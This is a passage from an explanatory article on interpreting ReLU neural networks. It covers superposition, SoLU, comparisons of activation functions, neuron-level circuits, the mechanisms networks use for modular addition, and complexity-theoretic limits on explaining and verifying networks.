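When only one feature is present, ReLU removes the unwanted −1 and the output is exactly correct. When both are present, they cancel, and the network can't distinguish this input from one with neither.

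Sharing is therefore worthwhile if the features rarely occur together. Suppose they are equally important and each is present with probability p, independently of the other. A network that stores one feature perfectly and outputs the average for the other has an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4. Sharing with ReLU produces an error only when both features are present, and its expected squared error is p²/3. If both are always present, sharing has four times the error of storing one feature. The errors are equal at p = 4/7, and sharing has the lower error below that. At p = 0.01, its error is about a hundredth of the error from storing only one feature.

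Without ReLU, sharing is twice as bad as ignoring a feature, even with the best biases, because the unwanted −1 appears every time. This is true however rare the features are. Smaller weights can make sharing in the linear model as good as ignoring a feature, but never better.

More crowded arrangements also rely on the bias. If five features point to the corners of a pentagon, activating one raises the readings of its two neighbours by about 0.31 and lowers the other two by about 0.81. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a negative bias can push the small positive ones below zero too, though this causes some distortion. Real layers have far more than two dimensions, and in 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.03.

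This strategy seems very well suited to language, because many of the things a language model has learned about rarely appear in text. Elhage and colleagues give themselves as an example. Models have learned about several of them, although their names presumably appear less than once per million tokens (words or word fragments). A neuron reserved for one of them would almost always be inactive.

The experiment compares ReLU with no activation function, so it doesn't show that ReLU is special. GELU would turn the unwanted −1 into −0.16. Tripling the weights into the GELU and dividing the weights out of it by three would leave only about −0.001. Overlap requires an activation function that can filter out small errors, and most of the commonly used ones can.

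A shortage of dimensions may not explain every polysemantic neuron. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons became polysemantic by accident, because of noise or a training penalty that favoured sparse activations.

### Why neurons carry any meaning at all

It is less obvious why any neuron should have a single meaning. The toy model above applies no activation function to its hidden numbers, so rotating all the stored directions together leaves WᵀW, and therefore the outputs, unchanged. Nothing favours a version in which each hidden number stands for one feature.

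Applying ReLU to each hidden number separately changes this. Suppose two hidden neurons have to represent two features, x₁ and x₂. They could compute one feature each, or they could compute a version rotated by 45 degrees, (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2. In a linear network both versions work equally well, because the next layer can undo the rotation. With ReLU, the rotated neurons output 0.71 and 0 when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, and the same two numbers when both features equal 0.5. The rotated version therefore loses the difference between these inputs, which one feature per neuron would preserve. Researchers say such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that the directions of the individual neurons are special.

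ReLU lets features overlap, but it also pushes them to line up with individual neurons. Whether neurons mix features depends on how rare the features are. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 hidden ReLU neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Doing this exactly takes two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so the networks had a fifth of the neurons they needed. As features became rarer, the networks went from one feature per neuron to neurons that mixed several, with some pure and some highly mixed neurons in between. Many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and a few others with small weights, so they would look monosemantic to someone who checked only their strongest activations.

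Activations align with neurons because the activation function treats each number separately, and many functions besides ReLU do that. In *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, Bird (2025) trained autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, and changed only the activation function. One version applied tanh to each number separately. The other treated the numbers together as an arrow, applied tanh to its length, and kept its direction. The two functions give the same output for inputs along the neuron axes. With the first version, activations tended to gather into clusters organised around those axes, while with the second they stayed spread out. An earlier study, *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), used tanh-like functions built around other sets of directions, and the activations lined up with those directions instead.

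These results come from small networks, but they suggest that some replacements for ReLU would make single neurons harder to interpret. An activation function with no preferred directions would remove the main reason to expect a single neuron to represent anything recognizable. Such a function might still have other advantages, since Bird found preliminary signs that the clusters came with larger reconstruction errors.

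### An activation function designed to separate concepts

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to encourage monosemantic neurons by changing the activation function of a language model. They replaced GELU, not ReLU, with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the list of a layer's weighted sums. Softmax turns the list into positive shares that add up to 1, giving larger sums much larger shares. If one of four neurons has a sum of 4 and the others have 0, SoLU outputs about 3.8 for that neuron and 0 for the rest. If all four have a sum of 1, each outputs only 0.25. SoLU therefore shrinks a feature spread over many neurons much more than one concentrated in a single neuron.

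In early trials, SoLU seemed to make neurons much easier to read, but models using it performed only as well as ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's numbers to a standard average and spread, made them perform as well as ordinary models at every size up to 50 billion parameters.

To test readability, evaluators looked at passages that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. For each of 60 neurons per model, they had a minute or two to find one rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, the share of neurons for which they found such a rule rose from about 35% with GELU to about 60% with SoLU. In the largest, 64-layer model, it rose only from 33% to 42%. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the 16-layer GELU and SoLU models,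 so SoLU itself may account for only part of the gain.

Elhage and colleagues worried that SoLU had hidden some features instead of separating them, because LayerNorm can enlarge the faint, spread-out patterns that SoLU has shrunk. Softmax divides every neuron's value by the same total, and LayerNorm cancels that division, so the layer's final output is the same as if the activation function had been x·eˣ. The competition between neurons therefore changes the values that the evaluators looked at, but has no effect on what the rest of the network receives.

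A team member then sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, the weaker activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. This check was informal and not blinded. The team later noted that they had become more pessimistic about the main test too, because a neuron whose strong activations fit one concept can still respond to others when it activates weakly. The absolute-value networks had shown the same pattern.

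The best evidence for superposition from this work may be that models performed worse when overlap was discouraged and recovered when LayerNorm allowed it again. Elhage and colleagues call this evidence circumstantial, which seems fair, since LayerNorm could also have helped training in other ways.

### Comparing ReLU with the alternatives

Oskin (*Through the Looking Glass*, 2026) compared ReLU with other activation functions more directly, by training language models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on the same data. Oskin used a neuron's incoming weights to predict which tokens should activate it most, then checked how well the prediction matched the eight tokens that activated it most in practice. The table also gives each model's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The ranges cover repeated training runs.

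| Activation function | Match between weights and behaviour | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | 34–38% | 25–27% |
| Logistic curve | 67–71% | 24–27% |
| Softplus | 71–75% | 22–27% |
| ReLU | 76–80% | 21–22% |

ReLU neurons were the easiest to read from their weights, but the ReLU models were the worst at predicting text. Their neurons also responded to fewer tokens, about 2.5 each by Oskin's measure, compared with about six for neurons using the logistic curve. Some of the readability may come from the network representing less. Among the GELU models, the runs that trained badly also scored higher on readability than the successful ones.

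GELU scored poorly because of the dip in its curve. Below about −0.75, a larger weighted sum gives a smaller output, and roughly 60% of the weighted sums in the GELU models fell in that range. The actual order is therefore often the reverse of the one the weights suggest. To check this, Oskin kept the weighted sums from trained GELU models but replaced GELU with softplus or the logistic curve. On a related measure, the match rose from 67% to over 96% with either replacement.

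The comparison between separately trained models with and without GELU is less controlled, because those without it also had a change to their attention layers. The ReLU, softplus and logistic models all shared that change, so it doesn't affect the comparison of ReLU with the other two.

The test also leaves out much of what people mean by a readable neuron. It measures whether you can tell from the weights which tokens activate a neuron, not whether those tokens have anything in common. A neuron that responded only to "apple" and "parliament" could get a perfect score. Still, the results don't support the idea that ReLU is unusually opaque, since GELU, which replaced it in many language models, did much worse on this measure.

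The gated layers in newer models may make individual neurons even harder to interpret. Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Networks often solve this problem using waves, with each neuron rising and falling at a particular frequency as the answer changes. On average, a neuron's strongest frequency accounted for 34% of its variation in ordinary layers and 17% in gated layers, although both kinds of network got practically every answer right. The waves were still present in the gated layers, but as combinations of neurons. Results varied between training runs, with standard deviations of 13 and 12 percentage points, and such tiny networks may be a poor guide to large ones.

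Other changes of activation function make little difference to a task like this. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) compared ReLU, GELU, squaring, tanh and SiLU (the smooth curve inside SwiGLU) on modular arithmetic. All except tanh led to the same algorithm, with almost exactly the same relationship between the waves in different neurons.

### Small circuits made of ordinary neurons

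Polysemantic neurons can still be useful units of analysis if only a few of them matter for any one task. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular task. Many researchers had assumed that circuits made of neurons would be too large to understand, and had turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

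Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that this assumption was wrong for at least some tasks. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons for each token it reads. The model had to choose the right verb after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". When the researchers held all but about 200 neurons at their average values, the model kept almost all of its preference for "have" over "has". When they held only those 200 at their averages, the preference almost disappeared. The circuits built from neurons were as small as those built from sparse autoencoders. The count leaves out the attention layers, which ran as usual.

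Neurons looked worse than sparse autoencoders in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons measured a layer's output after its last set of weights had mixed the neurons together. The mixed outputs have no privileged basis, and circuits built from them were about a hundred times larger than circuits built from the neurons themselves. A better method for estimating each neuron's importance closed the rest of the gap.

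Arora and colleagues also traced how the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They used their method to identify 257 neurons, then chose 23 with clear descriptions and sorted those into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of one neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

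Neurons in a small circuit can still be polysemantic. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one that helps the model say "Austin" responds to words ending in "un". A neuron can matter for this question and do something unrelated in another text. Arora and colleagues also say that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Oskin got even smaller counts by looking for components that were enough to produce a single token. A component was either a neuron or one channel of an attention head. In the GELU model, eight were enough, even with all the others at that position set to zero. Across twelve models from other developers, with up to seven billion parameters, the number ranged from two to sixteen. But the whole network still ran on the earlier tokens, so much of the computation had already been done.

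Explaining how a network behaves on all inputs is much harder than explaining how it behaves on one. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes connections that result from overlap between features as a central obstacle. On a single input, a researcher can ignore connections from features that are absent. To explain the network's behavior on all inputs, the researcher has to work out which connections are useful and which are side effects of squeezing many features into the same space.

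### How much of the mixing comes from ReLU?

Nobody has measured how much of the mixing is due to ReLU, but the number and rarity of the features seem to matter much more. In toy networks that used ReLU throughout, making features rarer was enough to turn neurons that each represented one feature into neurons that represented several. Elhage and colleagues also removed superposition from these networks while keeping ReLU, by penalizing large activations during training, though the networks then made larger errors. Replacing ReLU with GELU doesn't remove the mixing. Only about a third of the neurons in the large GELU models passed even a lenient test of readability.

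Superposition only helps a network that has some non-linearity, which ReLU provides, but so do its usual replacements. The choice between them can affect how well features line up with neurons and how easily a researcher can read a neuron's weights. But whichever is used, language contains far more things worth representing than a layer has neurons. Avoiding overlap seems to hurt performance substantially, since the early SoLU models lost as much performance as they would have if they had been a third to a half smaller.

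## Has any ReLU network been fully understood?

Researchers have come closest to full understanding with small networks that do modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. The task has only a few thousand possible inputs, the right answers are known, and it doesn't involve the many rare features that make language models so hard to interpret. Even so, researchers have kept revising the explanation of these networks since the first detailed one appeared in 2023.

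### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, with an attention layer followed by 512 ReLU neurons, to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The network quickly memorised these examples but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

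The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. During training, it learns an embedding for each symbol, a list of numbers that represents it. Nanda and colleagues found that the embeddings placed the numbers around circles. On each circle, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w is 360° × k/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The embedding contains the point's coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa), which rise and fall in waves as a increases.

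According to Nanda and colleagues, the attention and ReLU layers then combine the waves for a and b using two identities from trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The result is the point you would reach by rotating through both angles. Going past 113 needs no special treatment, because a full turn leads back to the start. The last set of weights compares this point with every possible answer c and gives c the score

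cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network adds the scores from its circles and outputs the answer with the highest total.

For example, in 3 + 5 modulo 7 with k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart. The number 3 is at (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 is at (−0.22, −0.97). The identities give (0.62, 0.78), which is the position of 1. The answer 1 therefore scores 1, while 0 and 2 each score 0.62 and the other answers score below zero.

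With 113 numbers on a single circle, the right answer scores 1 and two wrong answers always score 0.998, so a small error could change the result. The trained network used five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6, because numbers that are close together on one circle are usually far apart on others.

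### Testing the explanation

The evidence for this account is unusually good. Five waves, one for each frequency, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million scores. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula using waves of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's output.

A formula can fit well and still miss something the network depends on, so Nanda and colleagues also tested their explanation by altering the network. The network did much worse when they deleted any one of the five frequencies from its scores, but deleting everything except the five reduced its loss, the error that training minimises, by 70%. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and didn't change the accuracy. According to their explanation, the last set of weights uses just ten combinations of neurons, a cosine and a sine for each frequency,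 and the network did worse than random guessing when those ten were removed.

The explanation also let Nanda and colleagues track how the general method developed, by measuring the waves throughout training. They found that it formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on new sums was still poor. Accuracy jumped afterwards, as weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks the weights, removed the memorised answers.

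Nanda and colleagues showed which waves went into the ReLU layer and which came out, but they didn't explain how the neurons turned the first into the second. The identities require multiplying waves, and a ReLU neuron can't multiply two inputs.

### Clocks and pizzas

One way around this is to avoid multiplication. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks to add modulo 59. In some networks, they fixed the attention layer so that it gave both numbers the same constant weight. They called the rotation method Clock and found that the networks with fixed attention used a different method, which they called Pizza.

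The Pizza method starts from the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers on the circle. In the example above, the midpoint of 3 and 5 is (−0.56, −0.27), at an angle of 205.7°. Doubling this angle gives 411.4°, which is a full turn plus 51.4°, the angle of 1. For some pairs, the midpoint lies on the opposite side of the centre from the direction w(a + b)/2, but doubling the angle turns that 180° difference into a full turn, so the answer is the same.

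The weakness of the method is that the midpoint is close to the centre when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. Its direction is then hard to determine, and the scores shrink:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor depends on the difference between a and b, which doesn't affect the right answer. Clock scores don't contain this factor, so researchers can use it to distinguish the two methods. Zhong and colleagues tested the networks with one circle at a time. In the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. This network's accuracy fell to zero for particular differences between a and b, while the ordinary network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. Someone who knew only that both networks added modulo 59 could not have predicted this contrast.

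Many networks fit neither description neatly. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had clearly circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those for future study. Their test for circles was strict, so some networks that failed it may still have used waves, but less tidily.

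### ReLU neurons as rectangles under a curve

The Pizza method still needs to double an angle using ReLU. Zhong and colleagues described a rough way to do this with absolute values, which two ReLU neurons can compute, but the trained networks did something more complicated. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained the networks' method as numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles.

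Think of each neuron as pointing in some direction α. If the midpoint has length r and direction θ, the neuron outputs ReLU(r·cos(θ − α)), so it is on only when the midpoint lies roughly in its direction. Its outgoing weight to answer c is proportional to cos(wc − 2α), with the neuron's angle doubled. If there were infinitely many neurons, evenly spaced around the circle, their total contribution for each unit of r would be proportional to

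∫ ReLU(cos(θ − α)) · cos(wc − 2α) dα = (2/3) · cos(2θ − wc)

where the integral runs over a full turn. Since 2θ equals w(a + b), apart from full turns, this is the score the network needs. A real layer has a limited number of neurons, and each one contributes a rectangle to an estimate of the area.

A few neurons are enough for the small example. With five neurons pointing at 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°, the midpoint of 3 and 5 makes the first two output 0 and the others output 0.30, 0.61 and 0.08. The table compares the resulting scores with those from the exact integral, on the same scale.

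| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from five neurons | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.20 | −0.08 | −0.30 | −0.29 | −0.07 |
| Score from exact integral | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.21 | −0.07 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.07 |

Yip and colleagues found this arrangement in a trained network with 512 neurons and four main frequencies. Most neurons used one frequency almost exclusively, and their outgoing angles were very close to twice their incoming angles.

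This explanation lets us check the layer without running every sum. Putting all 3,481 sums through the weights leading into the neurons takes over 200 million multiplications, and the work grows with the number of sums times the number of weights. Yip and colleagues instead used the neurons' angles and weights to calculate the width of each rectangle. The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so the area of a narrow rectangle can't be far from the true area. This gives one limit on the error that holds for every sum, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of weights. One measure of how well someone understands a network is how short they can make such a proof.

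The limit on the error is valid but loose. For the four frequencies, it was between 0.48 and 0.70 times the typical size of the integral, while the actual errors were between 0.03 and 0.05 times that size. A limit of 1 or more would have been useless, so these limits do rule something out, but they are probably too loose to guarantee that the network always picks the right answer. Yip and colleagues say they don't know how to account efficiently for how errors from unevenly spaced neurons partly cancel.

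They also trained the same kind of network from 151 random starts. In 100 of these networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its incoming and outgoing weights. In 78 of those 100, the angles came close to doubling for every main frequency, and in 54 of the 100, the neurons were roughly evenly spaced. The account therefore fits many of the networks well, but not all.

Another finding is a reason for caution about high percentages of explained variation. Although the main network used Pizza, the Clock formula fitted its overall scores better, accounting for 98% of the variation compared with 86% for the Pizza formula. Yip and colleagues traced this to weak additional waves at twice each main frequency. These waves raise the right answer's score when the two numbers are nearly opposite, which is where Pizza does badly. The 14% that the Pizza formula left unexplained therefore included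 a useful part of the mechanism.

### Revisions since 2025

Newer work suggests that Clock and Pizza networks aren't very different. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, trained 703 networks of each of four types and studied groups of neurons that shared a frequency. Before applying ReLU, neurons in the supposed Clock networks also added a wave for a to a wave for b, with no multiplication. They also found the same disc-shaped pattern of midpoints in one Clock and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They conclude that the Clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

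This leaves most of the original account unchanged, including the circles, the frequencies and the final scoring step. Nanda and colleagues fitted their formulas to the neurons' outputs after ReLU, and applying ReLU to a sum of waves produces terms in which the waves multiply. The main claim that no longer holds is that the attention layer has to multiply the two inputs.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) extended the account to networks with up to four layers. It compares the method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 (7 × 13) that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime modulus such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors, but each wave still narrows the answer to a set of candidates,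 and the sets for different frequencies overlap at the right one. The number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

They also found, but couldn't explain, that one-layer networks without learned embeddings use every available frequency (about half as many as the modulus), while adding embeddings or more layers reduces this to a handful. They don't know how many neurons each frequency requires either.

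He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, say they have a "full mechanistic interpretation" of networks with a single hidden layer. Each neuron gives a noisy score, but the neurons' angles are spread so evenly that the errors cancel, as in a majority vote. They also explain how each neuron specialises in one frequency. It starts training with a weak mixture of all the frequencies, and the one that starts strongest and best aligned grows fastest until it dominates. Their experiments mainly used ReLU, but most of their theory is for neurons that square their input, so the claim to completeness is weaker for ReLU networks.

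Findings differ on the shape of the waves. He and colleagues found almost perfect cosine curves in the weights of ReLU networks that added modulo 23. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* reports that the incoming weights in ReLU networks trained to add modulo 97 are nearly square waves, which jump between a high value and a low one. Hand-built networks with 256 ReLU neurons were 98.5% accurate with square incoming waves and 97.9% accurate with cosines. Cosines did better when the neurons squared their input instead of using ReLU. ReLU may therefore affect the details of the network's method, though the two studies also trained their networks differently.

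The second study shows how useful an explanation can be. Some of its networks learned from data in which 30% of the answers were wrong, and they got only 0.4% of new sums right. Replacing their weights with ideal waves of the same frequencies and angles raised this to 95.8%. The researcher supplied the shape of the waves, so the networks didn't contain the whole method in working order, but a control with random weights indicated that the procedure wasn't simply inserting the answer.

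### Is this really an explanation?

One objection is that the explanation is much harder to follow than the task. A programmer can write modular addition in one line of code, and replacing that line with waves and integrals would make the program worse.

But "it adds modulo 113" describes only what the network does, while the waves describe how it does it. Only the wave description lets us predict which sums will fail if someone removes a circle. Defenders of the wave method also say that it is natural for a network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that shifting a number by a fixed amount rotates each of its waves by a fixed angle, so a network can cover the whole addition table with a few waves instead of storing each entry.

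It would be going too far to say that a ReLU network has no simpler option. Let s = a + b. Three neurons are enough to compute the remainder in the ordinary way:

r = ReLU(s) − 113·ReLU(s − 112) + 113·ReLU(s − 113)

For 60 + 70, this gives 130 − 113 × 18 + 113 × 17 = 17, which is correct. Giving each possible answer c the score 2rc − c² then gives r the highest score. This network would be very easy to explain, and it uses the same activation function. ReLU therefore doesn't force a network to use the strange wave method, which comes from what training finds. One likely reason training doesn't find the three-neuron solution is that it needs some very large weights, which weight decay discourages.

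Researchers are still working out why training tends to produce waves. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) proves that embeddings form a closed, coiled loop if the network has learned that the order and grouping of the numbers don't matter. But the proof assumes the numbers are points on a continuous loop, so it doesn't rule out the three-neuron solution. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that earlier work mostly showed what trained networks compute without fully explaining why training produces waves, and it tries to derive the waves from statistics of the training data.

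### How far do toy results carry?

Modular addition is an unusually favourable case. The researchers knew the right answer for every input and could test them all, and the network had only one task. Even so, Nanda and colleagues say the analysis took a lot of manual work, and that their measures of progress apply only to small networks on this task. No one-line program specifies what an image classifier should do, so an explanation of one would have to include what the network has learned about the appearance of thousands of objects.

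Results don't always carry over even to closely related toy tasks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) built on the work of Nanda and colleagues and looked for a common method for many kinds of mathematical combination, including shuffling lists. McCracken and colleagues report that later researchers examined networks trained on shuffles under identical conditions and found a different method. McCracken and colleagues propose a broader account that would cover both tasks, but they haven't tested it on the many cases in between.

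AI systems can now do some of this work. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to build, repair or analyse small neural networks by working directly with their weights. The model succeeded in all 448 cases where the weights and instructions alone determined the answer, but in only 514 of 742 cases (69%) where the answer depended on the network's behaviour on real data, such as photographs, that the model couldn't see. Of its 243 failures, 241 involved trained weights.

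The networks were small, so size can't explain these failures. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a researcher would normally have some of the data. But it suggests that analysing the weights exactly isn't enough to understand how a network responds to real-world data. Modular addition avoids that problem because it has only a few thousand possible inputs, all of which can be listed.

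## Is it provably hard to explain what a ReLU network does?

Researchers could try every possible input for modular addition, but a network with 100 yes/no inputs has too many possible inputs to try them all. A program might answer exact questions about such a network without trying every input, but complexity theory, the study of how many steps problems require, indicates that for several natural questions no program can do this quickly for every ReLU network. But similar theorems apply to many other models, including some that people find easy to read.

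### What NP-hardness means

In complexity theory, an algorithm is fast if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² for a problem of size n. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have a fast algorithm. The class NP contains those for which a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution.

Suppose a museum wants to post guards at the junctions between its corridors so that every corridor has a guard at one end or the other. Anyone can quickly check whether a particular placement works, but nobody knows a fast method that always determines whether a given number of guards is enough. This problem is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every other problem in NP. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would do the same, but an NP-hard problem may lie outside NP.

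Most experts expect that P does not equal NP, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no algorithm for an NP-hard problem is both fast and correct in every case. Many individual cases can still be easy, such as a museum with a single corridor.

A small ReLU network can represent the museum. It has one input per junction, which is 1 if there is a guard and 0 if not. For each corridor, one neuron computes ReLU(1 − xᵢ − xⱼ), where i and j are the junctions at its ends, so the neuron outputs 1 if the corridor is unguarded and 0 otherwise. The network's prediction is "yes" if these outputs sum to zero and "no" otherwise. With no guards the prediction is "no", and the smallest number of inputs that must change to make it "yes" is the smallest number of guards the museum needs. A program that could always quickly find the smallest change that flips a ReLU network's prediction could therefore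 solve the museum problem too.

### Measuring interpretability by computing time

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used this kind of result to define when one type of model is more interpretable than another. They choose a question about a model's predictions and determine how hard it is to answer for each type of model. For example, trees are more interpretable than networks with respect to a question if answering it for trees is in some complexity class and answering it for networks is hard for a strictly larger class.

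Their models take yes/no inputs and give a yes/no answer. As an example, suppose a bank approves a loan when

2 × job + savings + guarantor ≥ 3

where each input is 1 if the applicant has the item and 0 if not. An applicant with all three gets the loan. The table gives the answers to four questions about this decision, and how hard each question is in general.

| Question | Answer for the loan | Decision diagrams | Linear models | ReLU networks |
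|---|---|---|---|---|
| How few inputs must change to flip the decision? | One (the job) | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| How few inputs are enough to fix it, whatever the others are? | Two (job and savings, for example) | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does a particular set of inputs fix it? | Savings and guarantor don't | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| If only some inputs are known, how many ways of filling in the rest give a "yes"? | Three of four, given a job | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

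A decision diagram is a flowchart of yes/no questions, like a decision tree except that branches can merge. Barceló and colleagues use diagrams in which no question appears twice on any path. For a coNP-complete problem, "no" answers are easy to check, here by showing a case in which the decision changes. #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions. Σ₂ᵖ is a class thought to be harder than NP. Finding the smallest sufficient set of inputs for a network belongs to this class because even checking a proposed set is hard.

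It is easy to find the fewest inputs to change to alter a linear model's decision, because each input contributes separately. A program ranks the inputs by how strongly they support the current decision and changes the strongest first. For a decision diagram, the program works back from the endpoints and records the fewest changes that lead from each node to a different answer. Neither method works for a ReLU network, because the effect of one input can depend on all the others.

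These results partly support the common view that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks. But finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete even for an ordinary decision tree, and exact counting is as hard for linear models as for ReLU networks. Linear models do have a fast algorithm for approximate counting, which ReLU networks lack under standard assumptions.

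The comparison also depends on measuring time relative to the size of the model. This gives decision trees part of their advantage, because a tree already lists every case. A tree equivalent to a large network would be so big that a program taking time proportional to the tree's size would never finish, but the program would still count as fast.

Depth matters too. Barceló and colleagues show that questions about ReLU networks with 36 layers are harder to answer than questions about those with six, assuming the weights have limited precision and a standard conjecture about a hierarchy of complexity classes is true. Their definition of interpretability is best seen as a measure of how quickly a program can answer exact questions. They don't claim that it captures interpretability in general, since most definitions involve what people can understand.

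### How neurons can encode logic

Verification means proving that a network obeys a rule for every input in some range, for example that slight changes to a picture never change an image classifier's label. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can break such a rule is NP-complete. Given the activation pattern for an input that breaks the rule, a program can quickly search the matching linear region. Choosing the pattern is hard because the on/off choices can represent the choices in a logic puzzle.

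Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a compact way to do this. The puzzle is 3-SAT, one of the standard NP-complete problems. It consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable and four ReLU neurons for each clause. If a, b and c are the truth values of the three parts of a clause, the clause contributes

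⅔ × [ReLU(a − ½) + ReLU(b − ½) + ReLU(c − ½)] − ReLU((a + b + c)/3 − ⅓)

When no part is true, all four neurons are off and the clause contributes 0. With one true part, the bracketed neurons contribute ⅓ and the last neuron is off. With two or three, the bracketed neurons contribute ⅔ or 1, and the last neuron subtracts the excess over ⅓. Each true clause therefore adds exactly ⅓.

Soltanalian proves that rounding inputs between 0 and 1 to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so allowing fractional inputs doesn't raise the maximum. With m clauses, the output can reach m/3 if the puzzle has a solution, and otherwise can't exceed (m − 1)/3. A fast verifier that could always tell these cases apart would solve 3-SAT. The network has only one hidden layer, and each hidden neuron reads at most three inputs, so the hardness doesn't depend on depth.

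Soltanalian shows that adding a little random noise to the carefully chosen weights of such networks doesn't generally make them easy to verify. He starts from puzzles that either have a solution or leave at least a tenth of their clauses false, which are NP-hard to tell apart. He adds noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias. With m clauses, the noise changes the verifier's correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). An exact verifier that was fast on average over the noise, for every starting network, would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for all of NP. The starting networks are still artificial, and Soltanalian makes no claim about typical trained ones.

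### Networks with few inputs

In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) ask whether verification becomes easy when a network has few inputs. A program can verify a network by listing all its linear regions and checking each one. For a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n neurons, this takes about n^d steps, ignoring smaller factors. With 100 neurons, that is 10,000 steps for two inputs and 10^20 for ten.

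A much better algorithm would run in time equal to some function of d multiplied by a fixed power of the network's size. Extra inputs would then multiply the running time without making it grow faster as the network got bigger. Complexity theorists call a problem with such an algorithm fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT. Froese and colleagues prove that verification isn't FPT, even with a single hidden layer, unless the class of FPT problems equals a class called W[1]. Most experts think these classes differ.

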